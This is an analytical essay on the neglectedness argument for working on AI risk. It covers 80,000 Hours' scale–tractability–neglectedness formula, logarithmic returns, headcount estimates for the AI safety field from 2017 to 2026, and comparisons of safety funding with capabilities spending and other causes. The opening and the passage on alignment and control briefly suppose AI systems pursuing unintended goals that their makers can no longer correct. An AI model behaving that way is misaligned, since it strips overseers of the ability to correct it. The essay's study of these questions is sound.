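# The neglectedness argument for working on AI risk: few workers, high marginal value

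## Why would a small number of workers make one more worker valuable?

According to the neglectedness argument for working on AI risk, one more person can do an unusual amount of good by putting their career or money into preventing AI catastrophes, mainly because so few people are trying. These catastrophes include deliberate misuse of very powerful systems, and accidents in which a system pursues a goal its makers did not intend and can no longer correct. Human extinction is the extreme case. AI safety work is the usual name for the technical research, policy work and advocacy that aim to reduce such risks.

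The best-known version of the argument comes from 80,000 Hours, a charity that researches which careers do the most good and advises people on them. Since the mid-2010s, it has published estimates of how many people work on AI safety.

In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Advanced AI carries a real chance of catastrophe, so reducing that chance is worth a great deal.
2. Few people work on reducing it.
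3. The first people to work on a problem achieve the most, because they can take the easiest and most useful tasks. Each later arrival achieves less.
4. So one extra person working on AI risk does a lot of good, probably more than the same person would do on a problem of similar size with a larger workforce.

Robert Wiblin (2017) put the risk of a serious catastrophe within a century at between 1% and 10% in *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence*, a problem profile for 80,000 Hours. He estimated that fewer than 100 people were working on the problem, and told readers that "the easiest and most useful discoveries are still available for you to make."

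The argument also assumes that extra effort makes some difference, though short versions tend to skip this premise. The standard counterexample, given in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for strategically selecting a cause* (2013), is the perpetual motion machine. Endless free energy would be wonderful and hardly anyone is working on it, but one more engineer would achieve nothing.

The conclusion is about marginal value, the good done by one more worker or dollar, which can differ a lot from the average good done by those already there. For example, 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* cites an estimate that expanding childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa in the 2000s would have saved a life for about $300 in today's money. Large funders have since taken those opportunities, and the cheapest life-saving programmes now cost around $3,000 per life saved. A donor who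 expected the next donation to do as much good as the average past one would greatly overestimate its effect.

The marginal value of another worker also differs from the total attention a problem deserves. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2016), an Oxford researcher, argued in the talk *Prospecting for Gold* that climate change may deserve a very large share of the world's resources, yet one more person may do less good there than on a smaller problem that almost nobody has worked on.

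### From three criteria to a formula

The framework behind the argument began as a way to choose grants. In 2012 GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, included a shortage of other strong funders among the qualities it wanted in a cause. It had heard of a philanthropist who stayed out of global health because the Gates Foundation was probably finding most of the best opportunities there, and it thought this reasoning was partly valid. GiveWell Labs, the team doing this work, later became Open Philanthropy and is now the grantmaker Coefficient Giving.

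By 2014 the list had settled into three criteria. In *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas*, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky compared causes by importance (how much good a policy victory would do), tractability (how likely a victory was) and crowdedness (the opposite of neglectedness, or how much existing advocacy pushed the same way). He thought his team could assess all three only roughly.

80,000 Hours borrowed the names of the three criteria from GiveWell Labs in December 2013 and applied them to careers. It then called a cause tractable if there were definite interventions backed by strong evidence, such as randomised trials or a track record. AI risk could hardly have passed that test, and the grantmakers ran into the same difficulty. In *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, Alexander Berger (2014) reasoned that insurers and governments appear to give global catastrophic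 risks little attention, partly because much of the benefit of averting them goes to people not yet born. He thought a new funder might therefore find some easy opportunities, but he expected tractability to be a weak point. Two years later, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky called AI risk highly neglected and named tractability as his biggest reservation. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* still uses the three criteria, but it gives importance significantly more weight than a decade ago and tractability somewhat less.

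80,000 Hours instead made the criteria more exact. In February 2017, with Cotton-Barratt's help, it redefined solvability, its word for tractability, as the percentage of a problem that a doubling of resources would solve. It also decided to count only resources that people devote to a problem on purpose. Assessing tractability no longer depended on whether good evidence existed, because a researcher could guess at the percentage even where no trial was possible.

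With that change the three criteria multiply into the quantity a job-seeker wants to know. The formula in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* comes to this:

good done / extra person = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra person)

The first fraction is scale, the second tractability and the third neglectedness. "% of problem solved" cancels between the first and second fractions, and "% increase in resources" cancels between the second and third, which leaves good done per extra person. Only the third fraction contains the headcount. If N people already work on a problem, one more is an increase of 100/N per cent, which is 1% for a field of 100 and about 0.03% for a field of 3,000.

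On its own, the formula proves very little because, as *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* notes, it is true whatever the relation between effort and results. If every painter on a very long fence covers the same length, the hundredth painter is worth exactly as much as the first. The neglectedness term shrinks as the crew grows, but doubling a bigger crew paints more fence, so the tractability term grows to match. To infer a high marginal value from a low headcount, one must also assume that tractability stays roughly constant as people join.

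### Why returns might be logarithmic

Constant tractability means that every doubling of resources solves the same share, T, of the problem. Returns are therefore logarithmic, which is one form of diminishing returns. Going from N workers to N + 1 is log2(1 + 1/N) of a doubling, so the extra worker solves T × log2(1 + 1/N) of the problem. When N is more than a handful, this is very close to 1.44 × T/N. The value of an extra worker is therefore roughly proportional to 1/N, so doubling the number of workers halves the value of the next one. The 80,000 Hours career guide illustrates the rule with two problems, one receiving $1 billion a year and the other $10 billion. If doubling the funding for either would solve a tenth of it, the same progress costs ten times as much on the second.

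Cotton-Barratt made the intuitive case for diminishing returns in his talk. The first people to reach a goldfield pick nuggets off the ground, the next need shovels, and later arrivals need heavy machinery. His example from AI safety was that the first book on superintelligence mattered much more than the 101st would. This supports a curve that flattens, but not a logarithmic curve in particular, since many curves flatten. Cotton-Barratt had already given two arguments for the logarithm in a series of posts for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

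One argument starts from uncertainty about how much work a problem needs. Nobody knows, even to the nearest factor of ten, how much work it would take to build an economical fusion reactor or to write down a precise description of human values. Cotton-Barratt models such a problem as having an unknown threshold of work, with no success until it is reached and complete success after that. If the threshold is as likely to lie between 100 and 200 worker-years as between 1,000 and 2,000, the 100 worker-years in the first range add the same chance of success as the 1,000 in the second, so each year in the first adds ten times as much. In general, if the threshold lies somewhere between x and y, the chance of success by the time people have put in z is log(z/x) / log(y/x), and the chance added by one more unit is proportional to 1/z. Returns diminish in this model only because people don't know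 where the threshold is, not because they do the easiest work first.

The other argument covers whole fields and returns to the idea of low-hanging fruit. Suppose a field has ten problems that take about 1 worker-year each, ten that take 10 and ten that take 100, and that a problem's benefit is unrelated to its difficulty. If people start with the easiest problems, they spend 10 worker-years on the first batch, 100 on the second and 1,000 on the third, for about the same benefit each time. Cotton-Barratt found roughly the same pattern whether people choose their problems perfectly or work on all of them at once. A companion post, *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015), reports supporting data from areas including drug approvals and the history of research.

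He also warned that the approximation can break down near the beginning or end of a field, and AI safety in 2017 was near its beginning. 80,000 Hours likewise allows that returns can increase while fewer than about 100 people work on an issue, so that each newcomer adds more than the last. The claim that the next worker is worth most when N is tiny therefore depends on the logarithm where it is least reliable.

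*Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) derives the benefit of an extra unit of research as k × B/z, where k measures tractability, B is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, and z is all the work ever done on the problem. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce the three criteria, and took the match as some evidence that they were sound. A headcount, however, measures only current work. He showed that if resources grow at a steady percentage rate, current annual resources can stand in for the running total. The value of an extra unit is then about p × B / (R × ln(y/z)), where R is current annual resources and p is the chance of success by the time the total reaches y. He applied this to nuclear fusion, using spending of $5 billion a year, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time total effort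 reaches a hundred times its current level. On those figures, an extra dollar of research produces about $22 of benefit.

### The 2017 scores, worked through

Wiblin gave AI risk 15 points out of 16 for scale, 8 out of 12 for neglectedness and 4 out of 8 for solvability. The solvability score represented a guess that doubling the effort would reduce the risk by around 1%. With T = 0.01, adding one person to a field of N people removes 0.01 × log2(1 + 1/N) of the risk. The table applies this formula to three field sizes, the smallest close to Wiblin's figure and the largest close to 80,000 Hours' more recent ones.

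| Workers (N) | Increase from one more person | Share of the risk removed | Neglectedness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.014% | 8 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.0014% | 6 |
| 3,000 | 0.033% | 0.0005% | about 5 |

With scale and solvability fixed, the value of an extra worker falls thirtyfold from the first row to the last. It also falls within each doubling. If a hundred newcomers took the field from 100 to 200 workers, the first would remove 0.014% of the risk and the last 0.007%, with an average of 0.01%.

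These shares are small, so their importance depends heavily on the first premise. If the risk is between 1 and 10%, removing 0.014% of it lowers the chance of catastrophe by between one in 700,000 and one in 70,000. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, that saves roughly 11,000 to 115,000 lives in expectation. At N = 3,000, the figure is roughly 400 to 4,000, which is still a very large number for one career. All these estimates are proportional to the 1% guess, which nobody has measured.

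The scoring rubric of 80,000 Hours expresses the terms of the formula in points. Two points stand for a factor of ten, so adding scores is equivalent to multiplying the terms. A scale score of 14 means that solving the problem would cut the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point, and a score of 16 means 10 percentage points, so 15 means about 3. A neglectedness score of 8 corresponds to 100 full-time staff or $10 million a year. If staff and money give different scores, the lower one counts. A solvability score of 4 means that doubling the effort would solve 1% of the problem.

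Wiblin's three scores add up to 27. 80,000 Hours equates a total of 28 with each extra person reducing existential risk by 0.001%, so a total of 27 corresponds to about 0.0003%. Multiplying 3% × 1% × 1% gives the same answer. The logarithmic formula gives about 0.00045%, because under the rubric each newcomer adds an equal share of the gains from a doubling, while under the logarithm the first newcomers add more. The difference is trivial given how uncertain the inputs are.

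At 3,000 workers the total drops from 27 to about 24. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that one problem beats another when their totals differ by four points or more, and treats a gap of three or less as closer to a tie. By that standard, a thirtyfold difference in the number of workers would not be enough to choose between two problems that were otherwise alike. 80,000 Hours also doubts that the real differences between problems are as large as its scores suggest.

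## How many people has 80,000 Hours counted, and how?

80,000 Hours' published figure for the number of AI safety workers has risen from fewer than 100 in 2017 (Wiblin) to a few thousand in 2026. Hilton put the number at about 300 in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (2022), and within months raised it to about 400 in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (2023). 80,000 Hours gave the figure as "a few thousand" in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* (2025) and again in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (February 2026). The charity's 2026 career guide gives a smaller number for a narrower group, in the chapter *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*.

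| Date | Estimate | 90% range | Who counts | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 (Wiblin) | Fewer than 100 | – | People working directly on making AI safe | Estimate in a profile that drew on expert interviews |
| August 2022 (Hilton) | About 300 | 100–1,500 | People working directly on preventing an existential catastrophe from AI | Judged share of the staff listed in one database |
| January 2023 (Hilton) | About 400, plus about 800 in complementary roles | 200–1,000 for the 400 | As in 2022 | Geometric mean of three estimates |
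| 2025 (80,000 Hours) | A few thousand | – | People working on major AI risks | Upward adjustment of an outside count of 1,100 |
| February 2026 (80,000 Hours) | A few thousand | – | People focused on the most important challenges from AI | 80,000 Hours' own estimate |
| 2026 career guide (80,000 Hours) | Around 1,000, with tens on many other AI risks | – | People working on alignment and control | 80,000 Hours' own estimate |

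Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, and control means preventing serious harm even from systems that don't. The group being counted changes from row to row, so the fourth column matters as much as the second. If about 1,000 people work on alignment and control, then for the total to be a few thousand, another thousand or more must work on other AI risks or on work that covers several risks at once, such as general AI policy. That is possible, but it fits poorly with the guide's statement that many of the other risks have only tens of people each.

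### How Hilton got to 300, and then to 400

For the 2022 figure, Hilton started from AI Watch, a database of organisations working on AI safety and the people at each one. He judged what share of each organisation's listed employees worked directly on reducing existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disempowerment of humanity. He added up the results and got about 300 people. About two-thirds seemed to be doing technical research, and the rest strategy, policy research or advocacy.

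Hilton had to decide, for example, whether a given research agenda was about AI safety in particular. His total would be too high if the AI Watch database listed people twice or still included people who had left the field, and too low if it had missed organisations. One reader who looked through AI Watch at around that time could not find Conjecture, the Alignment Research Center or the Centre for the Governance of AI, all well-known safety groups. Hilton's 90% interval ran from 100 to 1,500 people.

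When another reader asked how a problem that had been near the top of the effective altruism movement's agenda for most of a decade could still have only 300 people on it, Hilton replied that his definition was strict. He had not counted the time he spent writing the profile, or anyone else at 80,000 Hours. He also left out:

- people still training for a career in AI safety;
- people working on other harms from AI, even where their work might indirectly reduce existential risk;
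- engineers who build AI systems that safety researchers might use but that have another main purpose;
- people trying to prevent great-power conflict, improve institutional decision-making or build the effective altruism movement, all of which might affect AI risk indirectly.

He thought the remaining unclear cases, such as operations staff at an AI safety organisation, mattered less than the errors in the data.

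The 2022 figure took three or four hours. Hilton spent about two days on the 2023 figure and made three estimates in full-time equivalents (FTEs), a unit in which two half-time workers count as one. The first used AI Watch again, this time with the numbers of staff and researchers listed for 2022 as well as the totals. The second adapted a method from Gavin Leech, who had argued in 2020 that academics contribute a lot to AI safety. Leech's method includes the share of academic computer science relevant to the problem, and Hilton added a similar allowance for other disciplines. The third used Stephen McAleese's counts of researchers at each organisation, with small changes to his categories.

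| Basis of the estimate | Technical FTEs (90% range) | Governance and strategy FTEs (90% range) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) | 347 |
| Leech's method | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) | 680 |
| McAleese's figures | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) | 348 |
| Geometric mean | about 312 | about 107 | about 419 |

The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product. For technical work, that is (196 × 580 × 267)^(1/3), or about 312. Adding governance and strategy brings the total to about 419, close to the published figure of 400, and about three-quarters of it is technical. An ordinary average would have given a total of about 458, because it gives more weight to the high academic estimate. To combine the ranges, Hilton assumed the distributions were roughly lognormal, which makes an estimate about as likely to be half the true number as double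 it.

The first and third sums are almost identical, while the one with a broad allowance for academics is nearly twice as large. It is also by far the least certain, because it multiplies a small and poorly known share by a very large number of academics. Academics could therefore be anything from a modest addition to most of the field, and the geometric mean doesn't show how much the estimates differ.

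Hilton described the rise from 300 to 400 as a better estimate "rather than a notable change in the number of researchers," so it isn't evidence of growth. He stopped after two days because he did not expect more work to change anyone's decision. The problem looked highly neglected at either number, and most of the remaining error came from poor data and disputed definitions. The value of an extra worker is roughly inversely proportional to the number of workers, so it falls by a quarter between 300 and 400, and by four-fifths between the low and high ends of his new range.

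Whether to count support staff makes a bigger difference. Hilton compared the number of researchers with the number of all staff at organisations where AI Watch had enough data, then used the average ratio to estimate how many people the whole field had in complementary roles. The estimate was 770, with a 90% interval from 2 to 2,357, which is too wide to be very informative. As a cruder check, Wiblin wrote in his 2017 profile that around half the staff of even a research organisation do other essential tasks. At that ratio, 400 direct workers would have about 400 support staff, roughly half of Hilton's figure.

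Adding Hilton's 800 would triple the headcount to 1,200. There is a good case for adding them, because the formula for marginal value uses all the resources that people deliberately devote to a problem, including accountants at safety institutes. Counting only direct workers makes the field look more neglected than it is under that formula.

### The 2025 count of 1,100

80,000 Hours takes its current figure from a 2025 analysis, which estimated that about 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff work on AI safety, 600 in technical roles and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. The same analyst's 2022 estimate was 300 technical and 100 non-technical. The analyst found organisations through web searches and Gemini Deep Research, a Google AI tool, and then visited each organisation's website. The staff numbers are informed guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles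 and published work. Where only part of an organisation works on AI safety, the analyst guessed the share.

The first version of the dataset had 70 technical entries and 45 non-technical ones. An exponential curve fitted to the technical data from 2010 to 2025 gives annual growth of 24% in organisations and 21% in FTEs. For non-technical work, both grew about 30% a year, and growth visibly accelerated around 2023.

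The 21% growth estimate is probably too low. The analyst knew each organisation's founding year and approximate current staff, but not its staff in the years between, and assumed that every organisation had always been its present size. For example, the data give Google DeepMind 30 technical safety staff in 2010, the year it was founded. This assumption overstates the number of people in the early years and therefore understates growth. One person who was around the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing research on existential risk from AI, compared with about 50 in the model, and the analyst agreed that 50 was too high. Growth from 30 people to 600 in ten years is about 35% a year.

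Most of the criticism, though, was that the 2025 total was too small. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley pointed out that the analysis measures how many people work at AI safety organisations, which leaves out many academics who work on safety, some of them full-time, without belonging to such an organisation or using the label. The researcher also noted that many Chinese groups were missing, and put the centre's technical staff at about 18 FTEs, compared with 10 in the dataset. Another reader thought that Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people, compared with the 30 listed.

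The analyst accepted the main point and described the number as a proxy for the size of the field. It is especially easy to miss people who divide their time, such as a language-model researcher who spends some weeks on ordinary benchmarks and others on new alignment methods. If 5,000 machine learning researchers each spent a tenth of their time on safety, they would add 500 full-time equivalents that would not appear in a list of safety organisations.

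The first version also overcounted in places. It listed Apart Research twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. It gave 25 FTEs to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, where a staff member thought perhaps a quarter of the work was specifically about governing the most powerful AI. The Berkeley researcher expected the omissions to outweigh the overcounting. So did a reader who noticed that the analyst's estimates for past years had all risen between 2022 and 2025, as more people who had already been in the field were identified. This reader calculated that if the 2025 data had gaps of the same size, the true number would be 50% to 100% higher. That would raise the count of technical workers from 600 to between 900 and 1,200, which fits the career guide's figure of around 1,000 for alignment and control.

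80,000 Hours adjusts the total upward for a similar reason: the count covers only organisations that explicitly present their work as AI safety. It estimates that "a few thousand" people work on major AI risks, not all of them focused on AI systems that seek power. Adjusting upward is easy to defend, but the size of the adjustment is a judgement, since "a few thousand" could mean 2,200, which is double the count, or as easily 4,000.

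80,000 Hours may have better estimates. Its co-founder, Benjamin Todd, told a reader of his newsletter that the charity had commissioned newer ones from a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, but had not published them. Based on his knowledge of the organisations in the field, Todd himself thought the number of people working on misalignment was in the thousands rather than the tens of thousands. That is compatible with the count of 1,100, but somewhat above the guide's figure of around 1,000 for alignment and control.

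### Safety staff at the AI companies

The definition makes the most visible difference at the AI companies. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) roughly estimated their staffing and concluded that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short digest of the column, the count was about 373 full-time safety staff out of more than 11,000 employees (3.4%) at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI.

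Mentat also notes that the column doesn't define "safety role". Alignment researchers try to make future systems trustworthy, while trust-and-safety staff mostly deal with how people misuse existing products, and counting both groups gives a much larger number than counting alignment researchers alone. Companies also differ widely from the average, with reports of roughly 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

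The 2025 analysis lists 105 people at the same companies, less than a third of Olson's number. It has 40 technical safety workers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, plus 10 people in governance at both Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and nobody at xAI. Its total for OpenAI is 25, against roughly 200 in Olson's count. The two counts are only six months apart, so hiring can hardly explain an eightfold gap. The analyst explained that the estimates for AI companies rest partly on published research agendas and include only teams working full-time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Such a count will miss people who publish little or who also have product duties.

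Replacing the 105 with Olson's figure would raise the 2025 total from 1,100 to nearly 1,400. So even on the generous definition, company staff account for only a small part of the gap between 1,100 and a few thousand. Most of the rest would have to come from universities, governments and organisations that work on AI risk but call it something else.

### Growth or a wider definition?

Taken at face value, these counts mean the field grew more than thirtyfold in nine years. Some of that growth is certainly real. In the 2025 dataset, 30 of the 70 technical entries are organisations or teams that started in 2023 or later, and they employ 243 of the roughly 620 active technical FTEs. They include the UK's AI Security Institute, with 50 FTEs, and METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, with 31. They did not exist in 2022, so a broader definition could not have added them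 to that year's count. Some of their staff will have moved from older safety groups, so 243 somewhat overstates the number of new people. Still, it would account for most of the increase from 300 technical workers to 600.

The non-technical increase, from 100 to 500, is less convincing. Organisations and teams that started in 2023 or later account for about 195 FTEs of the increase, including 50 at the European AI Office, which leaves around 200 to explain. Older organisations did hire, but the analyst also counted more inclusively. In 2022, after readers objected to a higher number, the analyst lowered the central estimate for the Leverhulme Centre to 4. In 2025 it was 25, and the staff member's guess of a quarter would reduce it to about 6. The staff member expected a similar overcount at other groups with a broad remit, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, which is counted as 15.

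The difference between 1,100 and something like 3,000 is due even more to definition. 80,000 Hours reports both numbers in the same passage, and the larger one includes people outside the listed organisations and people who work on other major AI risks. Comparing similar groups at different dates gives a fairer measure of growth. Hilton's 2023 estimate implies about 300 technical workers, and the 2026 career guide gives a figure of around 1,000 people working on alignment and control. If those categories are roughly the same, the core of the field more than tripled in three to four years, or grew by about 40% a year.

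The field may be about to grow faster. By one estimate, AI safety research fellowships will train 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026. Hilton's count excludes fellows during their training, but if a quarter of them then found full-time work in the field, they would add 500 to 600 people, about half the 2025 count.

The dispute over definitions affects the neglectedness argument less than these differences suggest, because 1,000 workers and 3,000 are only about a point apart on 80,000 Hours' scale. Growth matters more to someone choosing a career. At 40% growth a year, the field doubles about every two years, so a student who needs four years of training would join a field roughly four times as large as when they chose it, and an extra worker would then be worth about a quarter as much.

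## How does the effort compare with spending on capabilities and on other problems?

80,000 Hours' other measure of neglectedness is funding, which has grown faster than the headcount. In April 2016, funding for work on the risks from superintelligent machines was well under $10 million a year, according to 80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer*. Wiblin put the total at $3 million for 2015 and $9 million for 2017, and Hilton put it at about $50 million for 2020. The 2026 career guide from 80,000 Hours puts funding for alignment and control at $1 billion a year, about 110 times the 2017 figure.

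The $1 billion is a deliberately high, order-of-magnitude estimate. It covers only government and grant funding, not the safety teams that AI companies pay for themselves. It also looks high for the guide's headcount of around 1,000, since it implies $1 million per person. Hilton's $50 million, divided among the 300 or so people he counted two years later, comes to about $170,000 each. At that rate 1,000 people would cost less than $200 million, so the true figure could be several times lower than $1 billion unless much of the money goes on computing.

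### The capabilities side

80,000 Hours usually compares these sums with spending on capabilities work, which is research, engineering and investment intended to make AI more powerful or useful. Wiblin wrote in 2017 that people spent over 100 times as much on speeding up AI as on making it safe, which implies at least $900 million. In a summary, Hilton gives the 2020 figure only as "billions".

Hilton's footnotes show that he had little data on capabilities spending. The most relevant number he could find was the annual cost of running DeepMind, Google's AI lab, which was about £1 billion in 2020. Given the many AI companies in the US and a large effort in China, he guessed that DeepMind accounted for a tenth of the world's capabilities spending, which gave him £10 billion. His full range was $1 billion to $340 billion. The upper figure is the AI sector's total revenue in 2021, which is what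 customers paid for AI rather than what anyone spent on improving it. He was also unsure whether to count spending on better chips and data collection, and he noted that some of DeepMind's budget paid for safety research.

He added that even $1 billion would be around 100 times the $50 million spent on safety, but it is 20 times that amount. His central guess gives a ratio of about 260.

| Year | Safety spending | Capabilities spending | Ratio | What the capabilities figure covers |
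|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $9 million | Over $900 million | Over 100 | Wiblin's estimate of spending to speed up AI |
| 2020 | $50 million | About $13 billion (range $1–340 billion) | About 260 (range 20–6,800) | Ten times DeepMind's costs |
| 2026 | Up to $1 billion | $720–740 billion | At least 720 | Capital spending by four technology companies |

The last row uses the companies' own forecasts, which *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. In the third quarter alone, the four companies spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that the 2026 total is nearly three times that of two years earlier.

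The ratio of 720 to 1 compares different kinds of spending. Capital spending buys buildings and chips that last for years, and the companies expect to earn the money back from customers. Amazon's total also includes warehouses. Safety grants mostly pay salaries and earn no financial return.

AI companies' accounts need just as much care. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported that Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing shows revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the loss came from revaluing notes as the company's shares rose, rather than from research spending, and Anthropic's cash flow in the first half of the year was positive. Mowshowitz also counts roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power, but that is future spending, and much of the computing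 power will serve customers.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, gives a figure closer to a research budget. According to one leading lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers. That share still includes safety research and internal use as well as capabilities.

Counting people on both sides gives a fairer comparison. 80,000 Hours thinks probably fewer than 10,000 human researchers work on the most advanced AI, against about 1,000 on alignment and control. Both numbers are rough, but the ratio is probably ten to one or less.

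### Why capabilities spending might matter

The formula for marginal value depends on how much effort already goes into safety, not on how much is spent on building AI. Safety funding grew about 110-fold between 2017 and 2026, so under logarithmic returns an extra dollar now does less than a hundredth of the good it did in 2017. The ratio in the table makes safety look more neglected because it rose sevenfold over the same period, but that ratio doesn't enter the formula. On 80,000 Hours' scoring rubric, the growth in safety funding lowers the neglectedness score from 8 to 4 and, with scale and solvability unchanged, Wiblin's total from 27 to 23.

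In the student essay *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area*, Sadoff made a similar objection to the 2017 comparison, arguing that spending in a parallel field is a poor benchmark because the cost of making good policy varies so much. The $9 million might have been enough, however much companies were spending on AI.

The argument needs another premise for the ratio to matter, and one candidate is that capabilities progress shortens the time available. Wiblin wrote that rising investment had made the problem more urgent, and 80,000 Hours argued in February 2026 that if very capable AI is only a few years away, people have little time to avert the risks.

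That is plausible, but it raises the value of one more career less than it seems to. In Cotton-Barratt's model, nobody knows how much work a problem needs. If 1,000 people work steadily until a deadline, moving the deadline from 20 years away to 10 cuts the total from 20,000 worker-years to 10,000, so each extra worker-year adds twice as much to the chance of success. But a newcomer then has half as many years to give, so their total contribution stays the same. The result changes if the field is growing, because fewer people join before an earlier deadline and the newcomer does a larger share of the total work. At 40% growth a year, someone who starts now and works until the deadline adds about three times as much if it is five years away as if it is ten.

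So urgency can raise the value of joining now while making success less likely overall. But the date is what matters, and the spending ratio is a poor guide to it. Slower progress may not be safer, either. Gan's model separates the danger of each step up in capability from the danger of each month spent at a given level. Slowing down gives researchers more time to prepare for each step, but it also prolongs exposure to the danger at each level. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) goes further, arguing that faster technological progress can bring safety sooner.

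The other candidate is that safety work must keep pace with capabilities. This is clearly right for some tasks, since somebody has to test each new model and monitor how people use it. It is less clear for research, because a training method that reliably worked could serve many later models at little extra cost.

Gan's model assumes that safety research does have to keep pace, because what a lab learns about safety depends on the share of its computing power that it gives to safety, not on the amount. If a lab doubles its computing power every six months and always gives safety 5%, it learns about safety no faster than before. In that case a ratio is the right measure, but it should compare uses of computing power within a lab, rather than spending on data centres and grants for safety research.

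Even under that assumption, adding to safety work matters more than slowing capabilities research. In Gan's baseline, moving computing power from customers to safety research early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The best policy Gan tested that also slows capabilities research lowers the chance by less than one additional percentage point. The 75% is an input that reflects other people's judgements about risk, so the comparison between policies is more informative than either percentage.

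### Work that belongs in both columns

Some work makes AI both safer and more capable, which makes the ratio of safety to capabilities spending hard to calculate. 80,000 Hours lists reinforcement learning from human feedback as a safety technique. It trains a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Developers now use it on most leading models because it also makes the models better at following instructions and therefore easier to sell. A reader of Hilton's profile noticed the same overlap in interpretability and robustness research, which makes models more reliable in unfamiliar conditions. Both can make a company confident enough to release a model earlier.

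80,000 Hours counts only the resources that people intentionally devote to a problem, which settles some of these cases. Training that a company does only to sell a chatbot wouldn't count, even if it reduced the risk. But the total then depends on motives, which outsiders can't easily check, and many researchers have both commercial and safety aims. Gan notes that cloud providers can see whether a customer's chips are training a model or running one, but that telling safety research from capabilities research is harder.

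Where we draw the line between safety and capabilities spending hardly affects the capabilities total, but it could greatly change the safety total. Counting 1% of the four companies' capital spending as safety work would add about $7 billion, seven times the estimate for all grants and government money. The safety total would then be about eight times as large, so under logarithmic returns an extra dollar would be worth about an eighth as much.

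### Other problems

In its recent articles, 80,000 Hours relies more on comparisons with other causes. It compares the few thousand people working on AI risk with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, and the more than 8,000 at the World Health Organization. These comparisons suit the formula better because both sides are resources devoted to a problem. The guide also compares spending across problems.

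| Problem | Annual funding | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Factory farming | About $400 million | Philanthropy |
| AI alignment and control | Up to $1 billion | Government and grant funding |
| Worst-case pandemics | Up to $10 billion | Government and grant funding |
| Climate change | About $100 billion | Government and grant funding |

The rows don't all use the same counting rules. Governments and donors spent around $130 billion on preventing and limiting disease outbreaks in 2024. 80,000 Hours counts less than a tenth of that, because most of it would not help against a new engineered disease. It thinks the most useful kinds of work probably receive under $100 million. It makes no such deduction for climate spending, although much of that spending has little to do with the worst-case outcomes. Similarly, the Nature Conservancy figure includes all its employees, while the AI figure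 includes only people who focus on the most important risks. Under consistent rules, climate change would probably still be much less neglected than AI risk, but by a smaller margin.

80,000 Hours concedes that factory farming seems more neglected than AI risk in absolute terms, and ranks AI higher mainly because of its potential scale. On the figures above, AI safety receives two and a half times as much funding as factory farming, so an extra dollar increases factory farming's funding by a larger percentage. If AI safety receives only $200 million, it has less funding than factory farming, and the extra dollar increases AI safety's funding by a larger percentage.

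The guide estimates that AI risks receive less than 1% as much investment as global health. If the two problems were equally large and equally tractable, and returns were logarithmic, extra work on AI risks would be about 100 times as effective. 80,000 Hours believes that AI risk is larger in scale but less tractable, and that very large differences between causes usually shrink on closer inspection. After trying to balance these considerations, it keeps 100 as its estimate.

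### How much would be enough?

A problem can receive less than others and still have enough. But in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, 70% of respondents wanted the field to give safety research more priority. That supports an increase but doesn't show how large it should be, and funding has probably risen since. Most respondents also thought alignment was harder than other problems in AI, which is evidence that it is less tractable.

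Gan cites a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Gan also cites OpenAI's 2023 pledge to use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to align superintelligent AI over four years.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual GDP per head. Spread over two decades, that could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year. By comparison, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In most versions of his full model, Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified, even when he places no value on future generations.

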